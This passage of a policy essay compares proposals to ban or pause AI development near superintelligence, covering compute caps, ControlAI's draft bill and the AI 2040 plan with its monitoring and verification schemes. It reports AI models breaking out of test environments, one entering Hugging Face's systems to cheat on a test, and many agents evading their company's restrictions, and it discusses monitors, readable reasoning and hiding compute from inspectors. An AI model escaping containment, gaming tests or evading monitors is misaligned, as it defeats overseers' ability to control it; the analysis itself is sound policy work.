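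Small violations matter less under a low limit. With today's methods, a model secretly trained with slightly more than 10^24 FLOP would be weaker than the models that everyone could still legally run. A developer at Aguirre's cap would already have used ten times as much computation as most of the 2026 Claude models, so any violation would start from a much more dangerous level. Inspectors under the treaty also wouldn't have to judge how capable a model was, as they would under a limit set at human level.

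The treaty is much weaker against a government that breaks it openly. At the efficiency assumed in the table, a country with 100,000 H100s in a registered data centre could complete a 10^26 run in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues considered having governments destroy the chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this so that people could keep using existing AI, and instead rely on other countries to intervene in time.

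Neither plan has enough political support yet. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and propose starting with smaller steps, such as transparency and confidence-building between governments. Some supporters of a higher limit think a complete stop would collapse even if governments agreed to one. Governments would have to give up more under the treaty than under a higher limit, so the treaty would need more support both to pass and to last.

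## Bans that name only superintelligence

A ban that names only superintelligence would require governments and companies to give up much less than a halt to general AI would, and it has attracted wide support. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

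The statement has 71,390 signatures, according to its website. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that the signers include five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti notes that the political support ranges from Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

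The sentence does not define superintelligence, but an introductory paragraph describes systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system that only equalled the best experts would stay legal under that description. The signatories also do not say who would judge whether scientists agree or how much public support would be enough. TheZvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports polling that found 64% agreement with the demand and 5% support for the status quo. The scientific condition may be harder to meet, because researchers would have to agree that a superintelligence was safe before anyone had built one.

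The statement doesn't mention human-level AI. In their press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organisers contrast superintelligence with AI tools, which they say could help people flourish and solve pressing problems. A human-level system that works on its own doesn't obviously fit either category. Aguirre, who co-founded the institute, would in practice forbid such systems once they matched top experts at nearly everything, but someone could sign the statement and still want to build them.

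### ControlAI's twenty-year prohibition

ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, describes in more detail how a ban could work. Governments would first prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. They would then build international institutions strong enough to keep rivalry between states from ending the ban. Finally, scientists would develop a way to measure and predict machine intelligence, so that people could build very powerful AI and keep control of it.

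Miotti explains the choice of 20 years in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. It is partly meant to make planners ask whether their measures would hold for that long. Governments also take years to set up new institutions. Miotti expects the economy to keep changing in the meantime, and thinks AI short of superintelligence will automate the vast majority of labour.

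The plan has to work without a direct measure of intelligence. Miotti compares this to the study of heat before anyone had a reliable way to measure temperature. Computing power is the best substitute available, but it becomes unreliable as methods improve. ControlAI would therefore forbid several precursors, meaning abilities and activities it thinks lead to superintelligence or would make any other limit useless.

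Under the plan, AI systems could not improve other AI systems. ControlAI limits this rule to "found systems", which developers produce by mathematical optimisation instead of writing them line by line. People could still improve AI themselves, and could use handwritten programs to optimise other handwritten programs. One commenter asked whether the term covered nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT. It does, because training is a form of mathematical optimisation.

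ControlAI would also forbid systems that can break out of the environment their developers put them in. Miotti's example is OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024. During a security test, the model could not solve one challenge as intended because the challenge was broken. It gained control of the virtual machine running the test, started a new environment and solved the challenge there. It crossed one boundary by doing this but never left the server.

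Another rule would forbid "unbounded" systems. Before releasing a system, its developer would have to show which dangerous things it could not do, much as an engineer calculates what load a bridge can carry. This is fairly easy for a program that only looks for cancer in scans. Miotti thinks it is possible for general systems too, for example by keeping all chemistry out of the training data, but accepts that nobody has done it.

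ControlAI would require licences for general systems below superintelligence. Its briefing for British politicians proposes turning the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, into a regulator that licenses developers whose models exceed certain levels of computing power and certain scores on tests of general intelligence. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* adds that before running an AI, companies should have to demonstrate that it will not use forbidden capabilities.

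Applied strictly, these rules would also cover systems well below superintelligence. Miotti says developers still discover new abilities in their models a year after testing them. If so, developers cannot yet show what most general models are unable to do, and many chatbots now on sale would fail the test for unbounded AI.

### How precursor bans would hold the line

ControlAI has turned these ideas into a draft British law, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Alex Sobel introduced a bill of that name in Parliament in September 2026. The draft defines superintelligence, but most of its provisions concern three types of precursor that officials could observe long before anyone built a superintelligence.

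Computing power is the easiest precursor to observe. The government would designate the main suppliers of AI computing, and these suppliers would keep a register of how much computing they provided to each customer and, as far as they knew, what it was for. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report any customer it suspected of using its chips to break the law.

ControlAI also lists four skills: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against material improvement in any of the four, by filtering training data, not rewarding these skills in training, and looking for other abilities that might carry over into the four skills.

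The remaining precursor is automated AI research, which would be a crime in itself. An individual who intentionally did it could go to prison for life, the same maximum as for building a superintelligence. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

For example, if a company's new model turned out to be much better at hacking than its last one, a court applying the draft would presume from the improvement that there had been a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. A prosecutor would not have to prove that the model was close to superintelligence, but would still have to show that the company ignored the risk or took it unreasonably. Failure to take the required precautions would normally be enough to show this. Even if the company had broken no rule, a minister could order it to stop for up to six months, and could renew the order.

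Several precursors also give inspectors several chances to notice a secret project. If inspectors had an independent 50% chance of spotting each of three precursors, the project would escape notice only one time in eight. But a hidden data centre might conceal all three at once, so the odds of detection would be worse than that.

The weakest part of the scheme is the rule on skills. A model that gets better at programming will usually get better at finding security flaws, so a developer may be unable to improve one without the other. The draft also leaves unclear what counts as the starting point for an improvement. Suppose experts would object to a 10% gain in hacking ability, but each new version gains only 5%. After ten versions the gain is

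1.05^10 ≈ 1.63,

or 63%, although no single step was large enough to object to. Ministers could close this gap by setting fixed thresholds, which the draft allows them to do.

### Where AI-assisted programming would fall

The ban on automated research would not affect most programming, which has nothing to do with building AI. The difficult cases are in AI companies, where people already use models to write code for the next model. Miotti gives GPT-4 "considerably" helping to develop GPT-5 as a clear example of what to forbid. Using AI to transcribe a meeting of AI developers would be allowed, and courts would have to settle the cases in between.

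The draft bill's test is more precise. It would make automated research illegal if an AI system determines or materially influences the work's aims, designs or methods, and no person specified or approved them before each material stage. The table applies both versions to some common cases.

| Activity | *A Narrow Path*, as Miotti explains it | The draft British bill |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer has an AI fix a shopping website | Legal | Legal |
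| A researcher asks an AI for some training code, checks it and uses it | Unclear; depends on how much the AI contributes | Legal, if the researcher chose the method or approved it first |
| AI agents spend a weekend redesigning the next model's training, with no approval along the way | Illegal | Illegal |
| An AI designs a new AI chip | Legal | Illegal if the AI chooses the methods without approval at each stage |

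The boundary can move quickly, as the last row shows. Miotti said in the interview that the plan did not cover chip design, but the later draft bill lists the design of specialised AI hardware as part of AI research.

The draft would allow the research that Claude now leads at Anthropic under human supervision to be done in Britain, provided an employee approved the aims and methods of each stage beforehand. It would outlaw much of that work if employees mostly reviewed the results afterwards.

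Anthropic has tried to separate AI research from other work. When it released Claude Fable 5, it said the model would give less effective help with some research on improving AI, and it expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. That suggests a narrow rule could leave nearly all programming untouched. But the company didn't plan to tell users when the limits applied, and the programmer Simon Willison objected to a model that silently corrupted its answers. Anthropic walked the policy back after widespread criticism.

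### Testing a legal definition on Claude Mythos

The draft bill defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't mention human intelligence, so applying it doesn't require comparing people and machines across hundreds of tasks. A system could be superhuman at mathematics and medicine and remain legal, provided it could not defeat the state.

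Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company held back from wide release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, is a good test case. Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of the US National Security Agency, as confirming that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Protecting secrets is one of the functions of an intelligence service, so a prosecutor could argue that a system able to do this can circumvent such a service. British networks might be better defended than American ones, but the prosecutor could have Mythos tested on them.

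The defence could reply that stealing secrets falls far short of making an intelligence service ineffective, and that a person had to tell Mythos to attack. The second argument is weak under the draft's wording. A hacking skill counts as a precursor only if the system can use it independently, but the definition of superintelligence has no such condition, so a powerful tool used by a human attacker might qualify as superintelligence.

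A court could reasonably decide either way. If it ruled against Anthropic, Mythos would legally be a superintelligence, even though current models fall well short of the usual definition. Anyone who deliberately ran it in Britain could face life in prison. The draft makes no exception for security firms that use such a model to find and repair flaws. ControlAI could fix this by also requiring independent action in the main definition, but that definition would then exclude a system that needed one human instruction to bring down a government.

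The American bill has similar problems. According to the announcement *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, it would ban systems able to disempower humanity, including those that could undermine the US government, and systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Despite its title, the bill would go beyond banning superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules.

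Neither bill is likely to pass soon. Cappelletti says the American bill is unlikely to pass in the current Republican-controlled Congress. Sobel's is a private member's bill, and these rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons explains in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the British government has declined to support Sobel's bill but is exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

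### Whether a law can ban something that doesn't exist

In June 2026 Miotti argued for an international treaty in the magazine *Persuasion* and said inspectors could enforce it because advanced AI depends on a few firms. TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, ASML alone builds the machines needed to make them, and Nvidia designs most of them. Large data centres also use as much power as small cities and are visible from space.

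Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, replied in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He thinks intelligence is a subjective judgment, more like beauty than a measurable quantity, and that no clear test separates superintelligence from today's AI, or research that leads to superintelligence from research that doesn't. He concludes that the only effective ban would stop all related research and withdraw the leading models from sale. He thinks governments should regulate harmful uses instead.

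ControlAI answers that a law can define a danger without defining intelligence. Officials don't have to agree on what intelligence is to find out whether a model breaks into computers or whether AI agents are running a research programme. Miotti would also put the burden of proof on developers, so that uncertainty about a model's abilities would count against releasing it.

This answers the complaint about definitions better than the complaint about scope. The draft's main definition is still hard to apply in advance, since nobody can safely test whether a system would defeat an army. In practice, enforcement would rely mostly on the precursor rules. These could restrict many current systems, as Jerry Kaplan predicts, but would not require governments to withdraw all of them.

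He also objects that a satellite picture proves little, because a large data centre might be streaming films or processing orders. That is true of pictures alone, but the suppliers' registers in ControlAI's draft would show who was renting the chips and for what declared purpose, and inspectors could visit and test the systems. Customers could still lie about their purpose, so the registers would mainly help inspectors decide where to look.

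The disagreement is also about motives. Jerry Kaplan argues that AI systems have only the goals people give them. He cites an incident in which OpenAI disabled a model's safeguards and told it to pursue advanced hacking. The model broke out of its test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to find a way to cheat on the test. It then finished the task and reported its results. Kaplan takes this as evidence that the danger comes from the people who give the instructions.

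ControlAI's rule against breaking out applies regardless of a system's motives. If a system leaves its enclosure to complete an assigned task, the enclosure has still failed. The incident supports both Jerry Kaplan's view that the model was not pursuing an ambition of its own and Miotti's view that developers cannot rely on the limits they set.

### Limiting power instead of intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to regulating levels of intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society gradually, as electricity did, while people adapt their work and institutions to it. They think the important question is how much power a system has, meaning its ability to change its environment. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools.

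On this view, a brilliant system that can only answer questions may be less dangerous than a mediocre one that controls a power station. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on measures such as limited permissions, monitoring, audits and automatic cut-offs. They would also make society more resilient to failures and attacks, for example by improving computer security. They are wary of policies that keep AI in a few hands, because these concentrate power and create single points of failure.

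Campaigners for a ban have two main replies, one of which is commercial. Miotti points out that a company can gain in the short term by giving its systems more access, and ordinary users will also want to connect AI to their email and calendars. Individual owners may therefore give AI more power than is safe for everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that regulators should control access directly, as they do in aviation and medicine.

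The other reply is that some abilities let a system take power that nobody gave it, so a limit on permissions only works if the system cannot hack past it. Sanders and Casar say that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet by themselves and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Better security might have stopped them, and Hugging Face did detect the intrusion into its own systems. Still, the harder a model is to contain, the more its abilities matter alongside its permissions.

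ControlAI and Narayanan and Kapoor are closer on this point than their slogans suggest. ControlAI's legal definition is already about power over the state, and a ban on hacking ability would make Narayanan and Kapoor's access controls more reliable. They differ most on when to intervene. ControlAI wants to stop certain abilities from developing, while Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly let companies develop them but would control their use.

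### How close developers could come

A ban on superintelligence alone would let a company legally build AI that matched the best experts, fill data centres with copies, and automate most of its research. If the last step to superintelligence then took only two months, as in the AI 2040 plan's default path, a government might find out too late to prevent it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* has no protection against this, because its signatories left the details to governments.

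ControlAI's reply is that precursor bans stop developers much earlier. The rule on human approval is the most important, since it could slow research even when existing models are good enough to do it. As an illustration, suppose each generation of AI makes research 20% more productive, and that a new generation needs ten approvals. If each approval takes a week, a company can complete about five generations a year, and productivity rises by a factor of

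1.2^5 ≈ 2.5.

If approvals take minutes and a new generation takes a week, the factor after a year is 1.2^52, or about 13,000. Chip shortages and slow experiments would halt growth long before that, but the comparison shows how strongly growth depends on the time people spend on each approval.

ControlAI's draft sets no minimum time for human review. For the four dangerous skills, it does not count human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the test for automated research has no such wording. A company could employ someone to approve each plan within seconds and claim to comply. Extending the stricter wording to research would be a simple improvement, although inspectors would then have to judge how well an employee understood a plan before approving it.

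Miotti accepts that within a few years, as methods and chips improve, a project to build superintelligence could become too small for inspectors to find. This is a serious problem for a plan meant to last 20 years. *A Narrow Path* relies on international monitoring to address it, but the ban on automated research would matter just as much, because it would slow the improvement in methods.

A British law would also do little about projects elsewhere, since a company that did all its work abroad would commit no offence under the draft. The bill would therefore require the government to seek a worldwide agreement as well. An MP sponsoring such a bill concedes in PoliticsHome that it may not deliver an agreement on its own, but hopes Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to press for talks.

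## The AI 2040 plan to pause at the level of top human experts

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the most detailed plan for stopping just short of superintelligence. It starts with a deal between the United States and China, because a national ban does not bind other countries. In its year-by-year scenario, the two governments reach the deal in 2029 and let AI advance in stages to the level of top human experts. They hold it there from the mid-2030s and allow superintelligence only in 2040.

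AI 2040 recommends this course but doesn't predict it. In the story, the US government makes good decisions, while other governments behave as the authors would realistically expect, which includes cheating when it benefits them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also wrote parts of the plan. The authors wrote it as a story because they think most AI policies prove unworkable once someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed.

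### From the deal to the pause

In the story, a series of alarming AI systems convinces American officials that they are losing control. They fear that China would overtake the United States if it slowed down alone, so the president proposes joint regulation with China. AI 2040 argues that China could plausibly accept, because it has many of the same worries and is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

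Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. They first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Then they trace the existing chips and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other side's inspectors can visit. Auditors in the chip factories check that new chips also go to licensed data centres.

The deal also halts all new training runs for a time, though companies can still run the models they have, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) explains that the halt comes first because inspectors can more easily check that chips are only running permitted models than that a training run follows the rules. One possible way to check what chips are running is a zero-knowledge proof, cryptography that would let a company show that it ran the declared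 model without revealing its customers' data. Training resumes once inspectors can also verify that training runs follow the rules.

Under the plan, AI companies also have to publish all their research. This lets each government see what the other's companies are doing, and it weakens the motive to race, since a company gains little from a better method if its rivals can read about it. It also lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The AI Futures Project wants this because it fears that otherwise a tiny group, or even one person, would control the world's only superintelligences.

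Under AI 2040, the two governments raise a shared ceiling on AI capability from the early 2030s, at the same time and by the same amount. Existing companies still train the models and sell access to them, but only from monitored data centres. Other countries follow the rules in return for a share of the wealth, data centres on their territory and access to the models. The plan favours raising the ceiling by adding chips rather than by improving methods, because anyone who cheats can copy a method but still needs chips to use it.

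Under the plan, the governments stop raising the limit on AI capabilities in the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level of top experts. Millions or billions of these systems then work on alignment and nearly everything else. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed to a footnote in the plan in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year. Americans receive a "citizen's dividend" that reaches $1.6 million per person in 2035, after adjusting for steep falls in prices.

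Growth this fast could upset the balance between the two countries. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, then after ten years the American economy would have gained on the Chinese by a factor of

(2.5 / 2)^10 ≈ 9.

The plan therefore confines AI-driven industry to special economic zones, which all the parties monitor.

Around 2040, once researchers are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over a few critical matters, such as launching nuclear weapons. People still make ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon after, but Astral Codex Ten says the authors chose that pace for the sake of the story, and that people should be willing to wait until 2100 if necessary. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, confirms that the pause can continue indefinitely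 if alignment remains unsolved.

The pause therefore depends on someone judging correctly that alignment is solved. Governments that have waited for years alongside a rival may be too ready to accept a weak safety case. AI 2040 considers this possibility in its scenario.

### Why the authors would stop there

AI 2040 argues that top-expert-level AI could do the remaining safety research and that people could still contain it, but that they couldn't contain a superintelligence. If this is right, top-expert level is about the most useful place to stop, because weaker systems would do less of the research and much stronger ones might escape.

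AI 2040 also expects AI systems at the level of top human experts to be fairly similar to today's. Current models are somewhat misaligned, but people still get useful work out of them. AI systems may become better at scheming and find more options that their training never covered as they approach superintelligence. Expert-level systems would be only part of the way there, so methods that mostly work now might still mostly work on them.

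The plan doesn't rely on that, however. Its main argument for safety is control: arranging things so that even a misaligned system could do little harm. The systems stay in heavily guarded data centres. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them and refer anything suspicious to people, while teams of people and AIs keep testing the defences. Researchers also deliberately create some misaligned systems, under strict controls, to test whether the defences would hold.

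Researchers then begin the alignment work by using interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and better training to make the systems honest and cooperative in most situations. Next, vast numbers of these systems look for designs that people can understand thoroughly, or even prove to be safe. Astral Codex Ten mentions tens of billions of researcher-years of work. If a billion copies worked nonstop and each did as much per hour as a human expert, they would complete ten billion researcher-years in about two years and five months. How much this would achieve depends on how much of the research the copies can do in parallel.

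Under the plan, monitors would also follow each system's written reasoning, which therefore has to be readable. The plan assumes that companies freed from a race would have no reason to rush towards models that reason in unreadable ways. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That trend has developed during a race that the deal is meant to end, so it doesn't refute the plan. But if it continues until 2029, the governments would have to reverse it before the mid-2030s, when the plan relies most on the monitors. They might do this by making companies give up some capability in exchange for readable reasoning.

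Another doubt comes from Mitchell Porter, a commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), who thinks that millions of systems at the level of top experts would produce a superintelligence within a few years. He compares them to a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann and expects people to lose control of them whatever the rules are. A reply on the authors' behalf is that it is unclear who would build this superintelligence, since the deal makes all AI research on legal chips public and tightly regulated.

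The reply works well against a secret successor, but less well against the possibility that the group is already too capable to contain. The ceiling applies to each system's ability, and Genewein and colleagues, for example, would consider enough fast human-level copies a step to superintelligence on their own. The plan's best protection against this is that many developers supply the monitors. Another commenter doubts that any single trick could defeat every family of models at once. The plan's transparency rule may weaken this protection, because if every company can use the same published methods, their models will probably become more alike and share more blind spots. Regulators could require some variety, but companies would then have to use methods they considered second best.

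### How many chips could stay hidden

AI 2040 estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. The estimate assumes that those records are honest and fairly complete, and that few chips changed hands secretly before the deal. In the 80,000 Hours interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo similarly says that about 99% of computing power is in data centres that governments could declare.

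The remaining 1.5% would still be about three million H100-equivalents, since the scenario has about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. One government could hardly gather all of them, and in one branch of the scenario the covert project has about 500,000. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s. To keep every site below that size, the project would need more than 50 sites, although newer chips would let it fit more computing power into each.

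Ordinary devices would be of little use for secretly breaking the pause. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports an estimate that training one frontier model on phones and personal computers would take 5% to 10% of all those in the world. The largest successful training run spread across distant sites reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips.

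### Why a covert project might need a decade

According to the authors' calculations, a government that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. The reply to Porter in the discussion of Mowshowitz's review gives the main reason. Even a government that had prepared well would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading companies had before the deal. With 30 times fewer chips, a training run that took one of those companies three months would take

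30 × 3 = 90 months,

or seven and a half years.

Better methods would shorten this. If methods improved threefold a year, as they have over the past decade, they would make up a 30-fold shortage in about three years. For it to take ten years, methods could improve by only

30^(1/10) ≈ 1.4,

or about 40% a year. The authors have somewhat more room than this suggests, because a covert project would have to go beyond what the leading companies had in 2029. If an intelligence explosion needed ten times as much effective computing power as they had, the limit would be about 77% a year. That is still much slower than the recent pace.

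AI 2040 gives several reasons to expect a covert project to progress slowly. The project would have few chips for experiments. It also could not easily use the legal top-expert-level systems for its research, because inspectors would be monitoring what people used them for. The argument is weakest on published research, which a covert project could read too. Raising the capability ceiling with more chips instead of better methods would limit this problem, but governments would have to keep to that policy for years while companies had good commercial reasons to look for cheaper methods.

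A new kind of AI that needed far less computing power would also undermine the estimate. In the same discussion, one commenter asks about designs modelled on the brain, and the reply is that people have long thought about such designs without success and that the search has no obvious reason to speed up under the plan. But the plan's huge supply of expert-level AI might speed it up, because it could search much harder than people have. The monitoring would have to prevent AI from being used for this search, even when the research looked like ordinary neuroscience.

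AI 2040 estimates around a 10% chance that a covert project reaches even top-expert level undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or becomes significantly weaker by then. By these estimates, politics is a much greater threat to the plan than covert projects are.

### What inspectors could check today

The plan depends on technology that nobody can deploy yet. Astral Codex Ten estimated in July that the tools for monitoring data centres would be ready in one to two years. On 1 December David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, wrote that they still weren't ready. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres until the tools worked, and relying on inspectors and satellites in the meantime.

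A deal in 2029 leaves time to build the tools. But the AI Futures Project thinks companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, so governments might need the deal sooner. A sudden shutdown would also interrupt every business that uses AI, which could make governments hesitate.

Lui warns against putting most of the effort into verifying that chips only run existing models. This verification would be enough for the temporary halt, but the ceiling can't rise until inspectors can also verify training, which is probably harder. If the tools for verifying training never worked well enough, governments would have to choose between extending the halt and letting companies train without reliable checks.

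Dean and Larsen (2026), who helped write the plan, have since proposed a more modest measure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each AI company would log all its computing work and publish how much goes to making AI more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%, and 51% of the company's computing power goes to customers. They admit that simple logs would be too easy to cheat, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Even if that means six percentage points, auditors could easily tell 20% from 66%. But the method doesn't measure how much a company achieves with the remaining 20%, so progress could stay fast if its researchers found better ways to use it.

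### The case for a full stop

The main alternative in AI 2040 is Plan S, a nearly complete halt with no fixed end. Major countries would ban AI research. AI 2040 imagines the research becoming as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, and expects progress to be at least ten times slower as a result. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets out a similar plan in detail. They concede that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors, but they consider racing to superintelligence worse.

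Plan A's main objection to a full stop is that it would collapse before anyone had solved alignment. Astral Codex Ten cites arms control agreements as precedents. The START and New START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, but Russia suspended New START in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A long halt would also give covert projects more time, while better chips and methods would make them harder to find.

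The authors' own estimate shows how much time matters. A 50% chance of failure in the 11 years from 2029 to 2040 is equivalent to about 6% a year. If that risk stayed constant, a halt of 50 years would have a

0.5^(50/11) ≈ 4%

chance of surviving. This assumes that a full stop would be about as fragile as Plan A. The authors think it would be more fragile, because Plan A gives voters and governments rapidly growing wealth to lose if the deal fails.

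That argument depends on the economic forecast. Mowshowitz thinks the growth forecast is probably optimistic, but agrees with the journalist Shakeel Hashim that slower growth wouldn't change AI 2040's recommendations much. Slower growth would weaken the case against Plan S, though. If the systems produced only ordinary growth during the 2030s, Plan A would lose much of its advantage in holding the deal together. A full stop also has a political advantage because it sets a single rule, while Plan A requires the two governments to agree on every rise in the ceiling, and they could disagree each time.

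Supporters of a full stop tend to think alignment is harder than AI 2040 assumes, or that containment would fail. Mowshowitz reports that some of them welcome Plan A anyway, because they expect it to fail to meet its own goals but hope it will build support for a shutdown. He doesn't endorse the plan either, although he thinks it deserves serious work. He agrees with a criticism that the plan only works if alignment is hard enough to require it but easy enough to solve before the deal breaks down. A full stop would also have to last until people solve alignment, and they would have far less help from AI.

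Other critics propose dismantling the supply chain for advanced AI chips, so that a covert project could not replace chips that failed. Even if the project built a powerful AI, it would probably need robots and factories to take advantage of it, and these would be conspicuous in a world with little advanced computing. Dismantling the supply chain would also prevent the build-up of chips that Plan A allows during the pause. That build-up could make a later collapse of the pause more dangerous.

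The main counterargument is that hidden chips would matter more in such a world. A government with 100,000 secret chips would have little advantage over rivals with billions, but it might have a decisive one over rivals with none. Which danger is greater depends largely on whether inspectors can find the last hidden chips, and the plan's figures leave 1.5% unaccounted for. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) also notes that nobody has worked out a rival plan in a public scenario of similar depth, which makes the plans hard to compare in detail.

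### Whether governments would sign

China may reject the terms. Mowshowitz describes critics who think that China would accept equality with the United States in AI but never a treaty that kept it behind, and that the United States would insist on staying ahead. If they are right, there may be no deal both countries would sign. He replies that many agreements looked impossible until a crisis changed what governments wanted, and cites the COVID-19 emergency measures as an example of how quickly that can happen.

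Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan neglects countries other than the United States and China. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have strong positions in the chip industry, and they would bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and profits. The plan would also put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, partly so that each side could destroy the other's data centres if the deal failed. Friedman objects that this treats two sovereign countries as convenient pieces of land. The objection seems fair, although either country might agree for a high enough price.

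The American government might also take over the AI companies. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asks why a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands, since a takeover would be a simpler election promise. A government that owned the companies might still make a deal with China, but officials who had just taken them over might be less willing to publish all of the companies' research.

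The authors don't think the plan is likely to happen. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo gives a 5% to 20% chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it. Even then, he thinks there would be roughly a 15% risk of catastrophe. Together these figures imply a chance of about

0.05 × 0.85 ≈ 4% to 0.20 × 0.85 = 17%

that governments adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe.

The 15% chance of catastrophe is perhaps surprisingly low, given that AI 2040 puts the chance that the deal fails or weakens by 2040 at 50%. Even if every catastrophe followed such a failure, only 30% of failures would lead to one. The authors may be counting many mild failures, or expecting that safety research done before a collapse would still help afterwards.

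Overall, Kokotajlo thinks people probably could solve alignment but won't do so in time, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The plan's subtitle is "The least bad plan we currently know of".

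## What happens if a pause near human level breaks down

The AI Futures Project gives its own deal only about an even chance of reaching 2040 without dissolving or becoming much weaker. If the deal failed, the danger would depend largely on how quickly someone could get from the permitted level of AI to superintelligence. Arms-control experts call the equivalent interval in nuclear policy "breakout time", the time a country would need to make enough material for a bomb once it decided to break its promises.

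### Breakout time

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that bombs and most reactors depend on. Reactor fuel usually contains 3% to 5%, and weapons-grade uranium about 90%. Fuel is closer to weapons grade than these percentages make it look, because most of the enrichment work comes at the start, when a plant has to remove a huge amount of uranium-238. Making 1 kg of weapons-grade uranium takes about 218 kg of natural uranium, but only about 21 kg of 5% fuel.

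Engineers calculate the work by giving each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on x, its share of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

The work is the total value of what leaves the plant minus the total value of what goes in. Turning 20.8 kg of 5% fuel into 1 kg of weapons-grade uranium leaves 19.8 kg at the natural concentration, and takes

1.76 + 19.8 × 4.87 − 20.8 × 2.65 ≈ 43 units.

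Starting from natural uranium takes about 193 units, if the plant discards its waste at 0.3%. A country with a stock of 5% fuel has therefore already done 78% of the work. The table applies the same formula to other levels.

| Share of uranium-235 | Work already done | Time left for a plant that would need a year from natural uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | None | 12 months |
| 5% (reactor fuel) | 78% | Under 3 months |
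| 20% | 92% | 1 month |
| 60% | 98% | 8 days |

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran capped enrichment at 3.67% and limited both the stock of enriched uranium and the number of centrifuges, so that Iran would need about a year, instead of two or three months, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

On AI 2040's default path, superintelligence follows top-expert-level AI within two months. If that is right, developers who pause at that level are like a country that has stopped enriching uranium at 60%. They have obeyed the limit, but could cross it before anyone organised a response. *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI's critique of a plan to deter superintelligence through sabotage, also uses the nuclear term, warning of an extremely short "breakout" from acceptable uses of AI, such as writing software autonomously, to a decisive military advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could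 disable a nuclear arsenal.

AI is harder to control than uranium in several ways. Physicists can calculate how much work remains at any level of enrichment, but nobody can do that for AI. Human-level AI could also do much of the research needed to go further, whereas half-enriched uranium doesn't help run the centrifuges. And a country can lengthen its breakout time by diluting its uranium or sending it abroad, but it can't make researchers unlearn a training method. AI is probably easier to control in one respect, because a leading AI project needs huge data centres, while a bomb's worth of uranium fits in a small room.

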